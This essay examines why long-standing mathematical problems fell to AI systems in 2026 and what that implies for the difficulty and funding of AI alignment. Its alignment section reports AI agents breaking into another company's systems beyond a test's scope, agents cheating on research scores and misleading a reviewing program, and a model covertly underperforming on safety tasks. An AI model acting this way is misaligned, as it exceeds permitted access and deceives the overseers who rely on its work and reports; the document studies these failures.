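The record on mathematical problems is easier to read than the record of crash programmes, whose goals officials can redefine after missing them. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread along the number line, means exactly what it meant when Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. Mathematicians have also long thought it important. David Hilbert, who put it before the world's mathematicians in 1900, said that if he woke after a thousand years' sleep, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it, according to The Irish Times' *Has Michael Atiyah conquered the Everest of mathematics?* Mathematicians failed to prove it for 167 years, and in November 2026 someone did. Neither the problem's content nor its importance can explain why the proof came then, so the explanation has to lie with the solvers.

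### How long conjectures used to stay open

The research group AI Impacts collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated the list in 2020. Using that list, Bergal estimated in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* that the share of conjectures still open falls by half every 117 years. The estimate includes open conjectures as well as solved ones, because a problem still open after 80 years is evidence that such problems last at least that long. The data fit an exponential curve closely. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved each year, whether it was posed last week or two centuries ago.

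Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied 144 conjectures, 60 of which had been settled. They could not reject the simplest model, a constant 1 per cent chance of proof each year, but they did not trust it for prediction. Three other curves fitted about as well. The number of new conjectures had grown by about 2 per cent a year, roughly in step with the world's population, and the number of mathematicians had presumably grown too, so it was unclear whether individual mathematicians were becoming more productive. The list also underrepresented conjectures settled within a few years, because those rarely become famous.

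A conjecture often becomes famous because good mathematicians have failed to prove it, so a list of famous conjectures contains too many hard ones. This makes it hard to learn anything about importance from the list. Cotton-Barratt's model predicts a roughly constant yearly chance of a solution when effort grows steadily, but the record fits four different curves, so it is weak support for any of them.

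An attempt to use such data for a forecast went wrong in an instructive way. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly find every answer that it can quickly check. In 2010 two writers in New Scientist gave it a 50 per cent chance of being solved by 2024, using only 18 problems, all of them solved. Hisano and Sornette lowered this to 41 per cent. That figure matches what a 1 per cent rate gives for the whole period from 1971, when the problem was first stated, to 2024:

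1 − exp(−0.01 × 53) = 0.41.

The problem is still open, and by 2012 it had already gone 41 years without a solution. At the same rate of 0.01 per year, a problem still open in 2012 had a 1 − exp(−0.12), or 11 per cent, chance of being solved in the next twelve years.

### Seven problems chosen in advance

In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for each. It chose them before anyone knew how they would turn out, so the list avoids the bias of lists made from remembered successes. The statuses below follow MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, except for Navier–Stokes, where MathWorld still lists OpenAI's computer-checked answer as a proposed solution.

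| Problem | Question, roughly | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poincaré conjecture | If every loop in a finite three-dimensional space can shrink to a point, is the space a distorted sphere? | Yes: Grigori Perelman, 2002–2003 |
| Navier–Stokes | Can the equations for a smoothly moving fluid lead to unlimited speed in a finite time? | Yes: OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on one line? | Yes: Levent Alpöge with Claude, November 2026 |
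| Yang–Mills | Does the quantum theory behind particle physics have a rigorous basis, and does it imply a smallest mass above zero? | First half answered by an OpenAI model, second half open |
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly find every answer that it can quickly check? | Open |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes given by polynomial equations always come from simpler shapes of that kind? | Open |
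| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Does the behaviour of a certain function at one point reveal how many independent rational solutions a type of cubic equation has? | Open |

For 26 years, mathematicians solved the problems on the list at about the same rate as other famous conjectures. They solved one of the seven, compared with an expected one at AI Impacts' rate and 1.6 at Hisano and Sornette's.

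The prize does not seem to have caused even Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. According to Port's *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, Perelman worked on the problem for seven years, starting long before the prize existed, and then turned the money down. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes.

### From May to November 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems, without singling this one out, and it was one the model could solve. That summer the company published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which included the disproof of a longstanding conjecture about groups, the algebraic structures that describe symmetry.

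The first Millennium problem followed in September. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather, but for about 90 years mathematicians had not known whether the equations could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's AI agents settled the question. On 1 September the company's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They had been training a much stronger model for four days, and they set groups of agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others. Some groups tried to prove each statement while others tried to disprove it.

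Within about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents had settled an easier question about fluids without viscosity. Navier–Stokes now looked the most promising of the prize problems, so OpenAI moved agents to it from the others and gave them the new result. OpenAI also passed the best ideas between groups. On 5 September, 88 hours after the start, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a smooth force acting on a fluid initially at rest can make its speed grow without limit in a finite time.

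On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers, in 372 families of related results, after giving the same model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of reasoning by ChatGPT Pro, which anyone can buy. The most famous result was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis says that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie on the line down the middle of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a region at the strip's edge that narrows with height. The model excluded them from a band of constant width.

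Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November, after working on it for about six weeks with the company's model Claude. He chose the direction but, according to Hindustan Times, wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. The method also proves a broader version of the hypothesis, on which many other results depend.

### What decided the dates

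The Riemann hypothesis was as important in 1926 as in 2026, but solvers were more capable in 2026. If importance had been enough, mathematicians would have proved the hypothesis long ago, perhaps in Hilbert's lifetime.

Two attempts at the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 show the same thing over a much shorter time. In the summer, Anthropic asked Claude to try the problem, and Claude failed, although it found a related result. A few months later, Alpöge and Claude succeeded. The model had changed, but the second attempt also had Alpöge's guidance and could build on OpenAI's October results, so we can't credit the whole difference to better AI. The problem was equally important both times, so its importance can't explain any of the difference.

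Before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shown other mathematicians a draft of a rival proof, more than 900 pages long and written without AI. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that mathematicians are still working through it, and Masullo has said that it is far from ready. If the draft turns out to be right, people were also close to a proof, and AI may have brought the date forward by a few years rather than decades. That would change how much credit AI deserves, but the date would still have depended on what solvers had learned to do.

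Despite the Riemann hypothesis's importance, many experts spent little time on it directly because they saw no clear path to a solution, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. This is Hamming's point about needing an attack. The 167 years without a proof were therefore weaker evidence of difficulty than 167 years of concentrated effort would have been.

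Once the models were strong enough, however, importance made a difference. OpenAI tried the Millennium problems because they were famous, and it spent far more on them than on ordinary problems. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing power for the effort, and only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of the problems. Port cites an estimate of at least $10 million for Navier–Stokes, ten times the prize. Prestige and competition evidently mattered more than the prize money.

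The rumour probably did more than provoke OpenAI to compete. It also gave the company a reason to think the problem was easier than it looked, because one model's success is good evidence that a similar model can succeed. The rumour was partly wrong. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, but had not yet solved Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster's account also differs from OpenAI's. He told Scientific American that OpenAI already had a team on the problem, and that news of the pair's work led it to concentrate on fluids with an outside force. In both accounts, the rivals' progress changed what OpenAI used its computing power for.

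Fame did not determine which famous problem the agents would solve. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems in the same week with the same model, and each carried the same prize. The agents solved only one, for which an easier version had just given them a starting point. Of the roughly 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) that the agents produced, about 170 billion went to the other problems, including the easier ones. In September the Russian outlet RTVI repeated a report that OpenAI expected to solve the Hodge conjecture soon, but MathWorld still listed it as open in late November.

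### Did the model solve important problems more often?

For the October release, OpenAI gave its model 4,000 open problems. Comparing the model's success rates on important and unimportant problems would test how far importance predicts success. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison, because OpenAI did not publish a list of the problems its model failed to solve, as Hindustan Times (2026) points out. The overall success rate was about 9 per cent, if each family of results answers one of the 4,000 problems.

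The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the release solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, according to a ranking called Proof of Atlas. That is 18 per cent, twice the overall rate, but we cannot tell whether prominent problems were easier for the model because we do not know how many of the 500 OpenAI tried. If it tried them all, the model solved 18 per cent of the top problems and about 8 per cent of the rest. If it tried only 200 of them, the first figure would be 45 per cent. OpenAI may also have left out the problems that looked hopeless, and we can infer little about those from the model's success rate on the problems OpenAI chose.

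It is also unclear what the ranking measures, because Mowshowitz does not explain how its makers compiled it. A list of "top" problems probably reflects fame among mathematicians rather than how much a solution would improve the world. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical use. A less famous result in the same release, a theoretically faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, could matter more in practice, because computers spend much of their time on such multiplications. So far, nobody has found a case where the new method is faster on a real machine. Even within mathematics, importance is hard to rank beforehand. Martin Hairer, a mathematician who advises OpenAI on its releases, told Hindustan Times that a problem's real importance shows only later, in the new research it leads to and in how its proof helps mathematicians understand other problems.

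### What forecasters expected

Most forecasters thought the famous problems would stay unsolved for much longer, though a few of their forecasts were better than they look.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), 339 experts estimated when AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60 per cent chance by 2040 and 20.4 per cent by 2030. Among superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, the median for 2030 was 20.5 per cent. One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, explained his reasoning in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He noticed that the question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute said so, and that the institute waits at least two years after publication. He therefore gave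 2 per cent for 2027 but 40 per cent for 2030, since no result from 2026 can count before late 2028. Some of the low forecasts may reflect this delay as much as the difficulty of the mathematics.

That excuse does not apply to the later misses. Superforecasters gave a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026, according to Understanding AI. A week before Alpöge's announcement, the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035, and in July its forecast had been the 2040s, according to Mowshowitz, who adds that many users do not keep their forecasts up to date. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, said 35 days before the announcement that a proof needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within the following 40 days,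 it gave 0.05 per cent.

A forecast of 10 per cent is not refuted when the event happens, since such events should happen one time in ten. But nearly all the errors went in the same direction, and reliance on history is a likely cause. Mayland had reasoned from the fact that the Millennium problems had been around for about a century on average and mathematicians had solved one since 2000. At a rate of 1 per cent a year for each problem, the chance that solvers would settle two or more of the remaining six in the last four months of 2026 was about 1 in 6,000. It is much more likely that the old rate had stopped applying, because it described human mathematicians with the tools of their day, and by September they were no longer the only solvers.

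Decades of failed effort were good evidence that these problems were hard, but only for solvers like those who had failed. Assuming that they would be just as hard for capable AI is the opposite mistake to assuming that a problem can be solved in time because it is important.

Tao had made a much better forecast in 2025. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI systems would sweep through thousands of conjectures and solve many of them, perhaps including a few high-profile ones. That is close to what happened in October. His forecast a year later for the Riemann hypothesis was off by about 24 years. The 2025 forecast was easier to get right because it needed only some of several thousand problems to be solvable, while a forecast about the Riemann hypothesis depends on the difficulty of one problem.

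After the proof, some people seem to have overcorrected. In about a week, the estimated chance on prediction markets that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to more than 50. The proof was good evidence that AI systems had become stronger mathematicians, which should have raised the forecast. But it revealed little about P versus NP itself, whose solution may be far beyond them. Mowshowitz thought the jump was an overreaction, but that 5 per cent had been too low.

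### How automatic checking turns computing power into answers

Ten thousand agents can produce far more arguments than people can read, and most attempts at a famous problem are wrong. More computing power helps only if someone or something can pick out the correct attempts.

In mathematics, a program can check a proof. Mathematicians can write proofs as code in Lean, a programming language introduced in 2013. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from basic rules of logic. The kernel could contain a mistake, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

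Some invented numbers show what a check like this is worth. Suppose each attempt at a problem has one chance in 1,000 of being right, independently of the others. With 4,000 attempts, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − 0.999^4,000 = 98 per cent.

If people have to judge each attempt and have time for only 50, the chance of finding a correct one falls to 5 per cent. A fast but unreliable check is not much better. If it passes 1 per cent of the wrong attempts, 4,000 attempts will yield about four correct answers and 40 wrong ones, and the funder can't tell which are which. Making more attempts increases both in the same proportion. A funder can keep buying attempts and get an answer it can trust only if the check almost never passes a wrong one.

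Until recently, putting a proof into Lean took so much work that it was worth doing only in special cases. According to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, Tao organised volunteers to fill in the details of a Lean version of a proof he had written with three colleagues. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra put a Navier–Stokes proof into Lean in 17 hours.

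The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have been almost useless without computer verification. Claude's explanation in ordinary mathematical language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. A referee who read 20 pages a day would need 34 years to finish. The Lean version has 17 million lines. Two independent checkers accepted it, one in about 3 minutes and the other in about 28, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified both the proof and the statement it proves a day after the announcement.

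The 2026 results depended partly on checking done without Lean. OpenAI's agents settled on their Navier–Stokes proof before another model translated it into Lean, so they must have been able to tell good arguments from bad ones in ordinary mathematical language. Only 127 of the 372 October results came with Lean code at first. Mowshowitz notes that much of the model's reasoning went into checking its own work, and that OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, all from a group without Lean proofs. Three out of 722 is a low rate of known errors, though mathematicians have not yet read most of the rest closely.

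The kernel also checks only that a proof establishes the statement in the code. People still have to confirm that it is the statement they care about. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code is a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. This was less of a worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because Lean's library already contained a definition of it that Alpöge had not written for the purpose.

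Lean also can't check whether a proof gives mathematicians what they hoped for. They prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expected a proof to require new mathematics with uses far beyond the primes. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says that "we just don't know what the proof is". Alpöge and Claude have solved the stated problem, but whether they have also produced the new mathematics people wanted will depend on what people can learn from the proof's 17 million lines.

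Few other fields have anything like Lean. The number theorist Andrew Granville, quoted by Bulgarian National Television, says that mathematics suits AI because people can state a clear goal to a computer, which they cannot do when they ask for a beautiful poem. Science has clearer goals than poetry, but it can take far longer than mathematics to show which answers are right. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with Tao, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who was right that the planets go round the Sun but wrong to give them circular orbits. His model predicted their positions less accurately than Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred one. An automatic test of accuracy would have rejected the better theory, and it was more than sixty years before Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses.

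## What the stakes of AI alignment do and do not show

Alignment has no equivalent of Lean. If ten thousand AI agents each proposed a way to make a superintelligence pursue what people intend, no program could pick out the proposals that would work. Extra money and computing power may therefore achieve less for alignment than they did for the Riemann hypothesis. But the stakes have already drawn people into the field, and in 2026 led AI companies to hold back some of the work that brings the deadline closer.

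### How much effort the stakes have attracted

Nobody keeps an official count of alignment researchers. In a 2023 essay, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who soon afterwards joined OpenAI's alignment team, put the number at about 300 worldwide, against perhaps 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. Stephen McAleese counted about 600 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and about 500 more on policy and other non-technical safety work. The two counts use different definitions, so they do not show exactly how fast the field grew.

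The gap in money is wider. Philanthropists, who paid for much of the early work on AI safety, gave the field roughly $100 million a year in the mid-2020s. In 2025 Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $400 billion on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

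These comparisons leave out what the companies spend on alignment, which may now be the largest part of the total. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that Anthropic, which he heads, has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks. That fraction is hard to estimate, partly because safety work overlaps with product work. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company would do some of this work even if nobody feared superintelligence.

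Effort does respond to the stakes. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) points out that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Such moves probably cost less than the ones Myers measured in medicine, because capabilities and safety researchers already use the same models and tools.

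The belief that AI will soon outperform people makes alignment important, but it also gives investors a reason to fund the companies building AI, which brings the deadline for alignment closer. Funding cancer research, by contrast, does not give more people cancer. WPXI reports that in autumn 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

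The number of alignment researchers can rise while the work they finish in time falls, if the deadline also moves closer. For example, 1,000 researchers with six years left can do 6,000 researcher-years of work, but 2,000 researchers with two years left can do only 4,000.

### OpenAI's four-year goal

In July 2023 OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the new team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. The company promised them a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

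OpenAI warned in its announcement that superintelligence could lead to human extinction, but it also gave separate reasons to think alignment could be solved. It said that some ideas had shown promise in early experiments, and that researchers were getting better at measuring progress and could test many ideas on existing models. It also said that success was not guaranteed.

Ten months later Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work among other groups. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the one-fifth share it had been promised.

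The episode is better evidence of how much effort a company will make than of how hard the problem is. A company can believe that a problem threatens everyone, say so in public, set a date and a budget, and still give the computing power to its products. The team never got the resources it was promised, so its end is poor evidence of what those resources would have achieved, much as the missed fusion deadline of 2000 is poor evidence of what a fully funded fusion programme would have achieved. The four-year deadline falls in July 2027. Leike kept to the strategy after leaving. In a grant proposal, Jacques Thibodeau cites him as still believing in 2025 that automated alignment research was the best bet for the medium term.

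### What AI researchers said in surveys

AI Impacts has surveyed large numbers of AI researchers about alignment. Each survey described Stuart Russell's argument that if a system's goal omits something people care about, the system may sacrifice that thing to achieve the goal. It then asked separately about three things people often conflate: how important this problem was, how hard it was compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it was to work on at the time.

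In 2023, 54 per cent of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. The share who put it among the most important had risen from 5 per cent in 2016 to 13 per cent. In 2023, 57 per cent also thought it harder or much harder than other problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on. In 2016, 63 per cent had thought work on it less valuable than work on other problems.

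These answers are consistent because the value of a year's work depends on both the stakes and how much the work improves the chance of success. A respondent could think alignment was vital but still too hard to make progress on, or think it was too early to study it because the dangerous systems did not exist yet. So most of these researchers accepted that the problem mattered without concluding that they had a good way to attack it. However, they answered before anyone had seen the AI agents of 2026. Amodei now thinks the lack of systems to study was a good reason to wait but no longer applies.

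### Reasons about the problem and reasons about the stakes

People usually give several reasons at once for thinking alignment can or can't be solved. To see which of them bear on how hard the problem is, we can imagine that a misaligned superintelligence would be only a nuisance and ask whether each reason still holds.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives three reasons in one sentence for not stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and "it is possible to build AI safely". The first two are about what the world could lose or gain, so they explain why someone would want safe AI to be possible. Only the third is about alignment, and Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes it.

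Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. This argument doesn't depend on how bad failure would be, but it shows only that developers can reduce the risk. To support his further claim that the right choices can make the risk "very small", he would need to show how much each of these methods can reduce it in systems much more capable than today's.

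Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) is optimistic in a similar way. He called controlling systems much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable problem, though he feared that things could go wrong if AI progress suddenly accelerated. His reasons for optimism were technical. He thought AI systems could help people check other systems' work, and that the first systems able to do alignment research could do much of what remained. But his optimism also depended on what people would do, since he called for a far more serious effort than he saw.

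Evan Hubinger, Leike's colleague at Anthropic, is more cautious about the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he accepted that most current models were fairly well aligned. But he thought the hardest parts of the problem had not arrived yet, because people could still check most of what models did and developers were only beginning to train them on long real-world tasks, where seeking power might help a model succeed. On this view, the good behaviour of current models is weaker evidence about how a superintelligence would behave than it seems.

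Yudkowsky thinks a solution exists but expects researchers to miss the deadline. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). It does not think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help.

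These people disagree mainly about whether what researchers learn from today's systems will hold for much more capable ones. They agree about the stakes, so the stakes cannot settle the disagreement. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested in 2023 that each person assign probabilities across a scale of difficulty that runs from trivial, through building a steam engine, the Apollo programme and solving P versus NP, to impossible. The log-uniform model roughly describes the position of someone who is unsure where alignment lies on that scale.

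### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers put alignment at the far end of the scale of difficulty and offer proofs to support this. In 1953 Henry Rice extended Turing's result about halting to almost any question about what a program does. For instance, no program can tell, for every other program, whether that program will ever produce a certain output. So no general test can tell, for every possible AI system, whether its behaviour is aligned.

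*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists 40 results and conjectures that limit what AI or its designers can do, and sorts them into five kinds. Some are limits on deduction, such as Rice's theorem. Others are limits on induction, which arise because many theories fit any finite set of observations, so a model's past behaviour never fully determines what it will do next. A third kind arises when two different internal mechanisms produce the same outputs and an observer cannot tell which is at work. A fourth consists of trade-offs that prevent designers from satisfying every reasonable demand at once, just as no voting system has all the properties people want. The fifth covers problems whose solutions would take too much computing power to find.

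Some of the 40 impossibility results are unproved. The table marks Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it) as unproven, and describes the uncontrollability of AI as proved only under "degenerate conditions". Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the limits on deduction rule out a 100 per cent guarantee of security, but engineers have always built bridges and aircraft without such a guarantee.

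A developer also needs to check only one system, not every possible system. It can design that system to be easier to check, just as programmers can write loops that are certain to end. But today's models are produced by training, and nobody designs their inner workings line by line.

Großmann makes the more careful case in three stages. People disagree about what a system should be aligned with, and AI may itself change what they want. Even if they agreed on a target, they could not guarantee that a system would meet it in every situation. And even if each system met its target, many systems interacting with people and each other could still do harm.

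For the middle claim, Großmann cites proofs that checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems whose answers a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a method that avoids enormous running times in the worst cases. Because these results concern the worst case, they leave room for the narrow successes he allows. He considers a proposal by David Dalrymple and colleagues to combine a model of the world, a precise definition of safety and a program that proves a system will meet that definition. He replies that the proof would be only as good as the model of the world.

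He also answers the objection that approximate alignment might be good enough. If a system fails once in a million tasks and people give it 100 million tasks a day, it fails 100 times a day. Unlike the theorems, this argument depends partly on the stakes. People could tolerate a hundred rude replies a day, but not a hundred attempts to seize control of a power grid. So the more harm each failure can do, the lower the failure rate has to be for the problem to count as solved.

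### When failure leaves no second attempt

The stakes can make alignment harder in another way, by removing the chance to learn from mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a method for aligning a superintelligence has a 30 per cent chance of working, and that researchers who fail can devise another with an independent 30 per cent chance. With five attempts, they would succeed with a probability of

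1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent.

If the first failure is fatal, the chance of success is 30 per cent. Yudkowsky expects failure partly for this reason, which would not apply if a misaligned superintelligence were only a nuisance.

Researchers do get repeated attempts with weaker systems. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. According to METR's investigation, which Großmann quotes, one agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but carried on because other agents were doing it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training.

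Nobody was hurt, and companies could study what went wrong. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If failures get worse gradually like this, developers may survive many of them, and learn from them, before a fatal one. Yudkowsky worries that the methods they develop in response will work on every system before the first one that can defeat them.

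### AI systems as alignment researchers

OpenAI's 2023 plan relied on AI to do alignment research, and by 2026 AI could do this for one kind of alignment problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and revealing private information. For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open model to behave better.

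An agent reads the research literature, proposes a method, writes a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trains the model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scores the model on three to five tests. The agents share their results and can build on one another's code, for up to 48 hours. The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

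(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

If a model was honest 60 per cent of the time and training raises that to 80 per cent, the score is one half. The program combines the test scores using a geometric mean, so a method that scores 80 per cent on one test and 20 per cent on another gets 40 per cent overall. A method that fails to improve any one test gets zero. The program also rejects methods that significantly damage the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

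The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen, to models up to 4.7 times as large, and, in nearly all cases, to conversations in which another AI system tried to provoke the bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The 30 ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding GPUs, and a researcher cost $150. Five agents working for 48 hours therefore cost $960, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight-hour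 day.

Human guidance had no measurable benefit, as agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction. In a separate trial on a much stronger model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, close to the 72 per cent scored by the version Anthropic released.

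This is the best evidence so far that money can buy progress on alignment. A funder who can measure a failure can now pay for hundreds of attempts to fix it and keep the one that works. Customers and regulators also notice the ten failures, so companies have reasons to fix them whatever they believe about superintelligence.

Even here, some agents tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Mostly, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance, but some tried to copy the format of the tests into the training data or to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the cheating attempts became a reported result. However, the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and more capable ones might try harder.

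### Research that no test can score

Many of the questions that matter most for superintelligence have no reliable test. Researchers cannot measure a failure that nobody has thought of, or one that appears only in systems that do not exist yet. A model that behaves well only when it detects that researchers are watching will pass the same tests as one that always behaves well. Testing whether people can supervise a system smarter than they are would require researchers to know when its answers are right, which they cannot judge.

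In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. They point out that training AI on people's approval is not enough, because people can approve of work that is wrong. They see two alternatives. Developers can train the AI on research that people can check and hope its good habits carry over to research that people can't check. Or developers can split a hard question into parts that people can check, but the conclusion someone draws from those parts may be wrong even if each part is sound.

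They mainly fear systematic errors that nobody notices. A hundred researchers who make unrelated mistakes will catch many of one another's, but a hundred copies of one model may all make the same mistake and confirm one another's results. The developer would then have a large body of research in favour of releasing an unsafe system, and running more copies would only make the case look stronger.

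In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one part of this judgement, choosing between research proposals. They used Claude to write proposals for AI safety experiments and asked experienced researchers to score them. Four researchers read each set, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Pairs of researchers still often disagreed. Discussion, together with leaving out weakly held judgements, raised their agreement from 53 to 68 per cent.

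Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that a researcher would choose the preferred proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test was too small to distinguish most of the models' scores from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

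A small shortfall in judgement matters more when someone has to make many choices in a row. If eight proposals compete in a three-round knockout and each judgement is independent, a judge who is right 77 per cent of the time in each comparison picks the best proposal 46 per cent of the time. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time picks it 22 per cent of the time, and someone guessing would pick it 12.5 per cent of the time.

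The test used only 92 comparisons, so each model's score could be about 10 points too high or too low. Fable 5 scored 69 per cent on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, and thought neither they nor the models had enough to form a considered opinion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which would succeed, so the test counts the researchers' preferences as the correct answers. An AI system that judged proposals better than the researchers could therefore score lower for disagreeing with them.

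AI does much better when every idea gets a score, as in the agents' contest with the 28 researchers. Capabilities research can usually be measured this way, because a better model gets higher scores or costs less to run. The same agents may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. Chen and colleagues expect something like this, because harder alignment failures may show up only after days of work, while feedback on capability is easier to get.

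AI models may also underperform on safety research even when they are capable of doing it well. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matching tasks framed as capabilities research.

### Buying time

People may also respond to the high stakes by postponing the date by which they need a solution. The deadline for solving alignment depends on when companies build systems that would be dangerous if misaligned, and companies can choose to build them later. People have much less control over the deadline for dealing with a disease or an asteroid.

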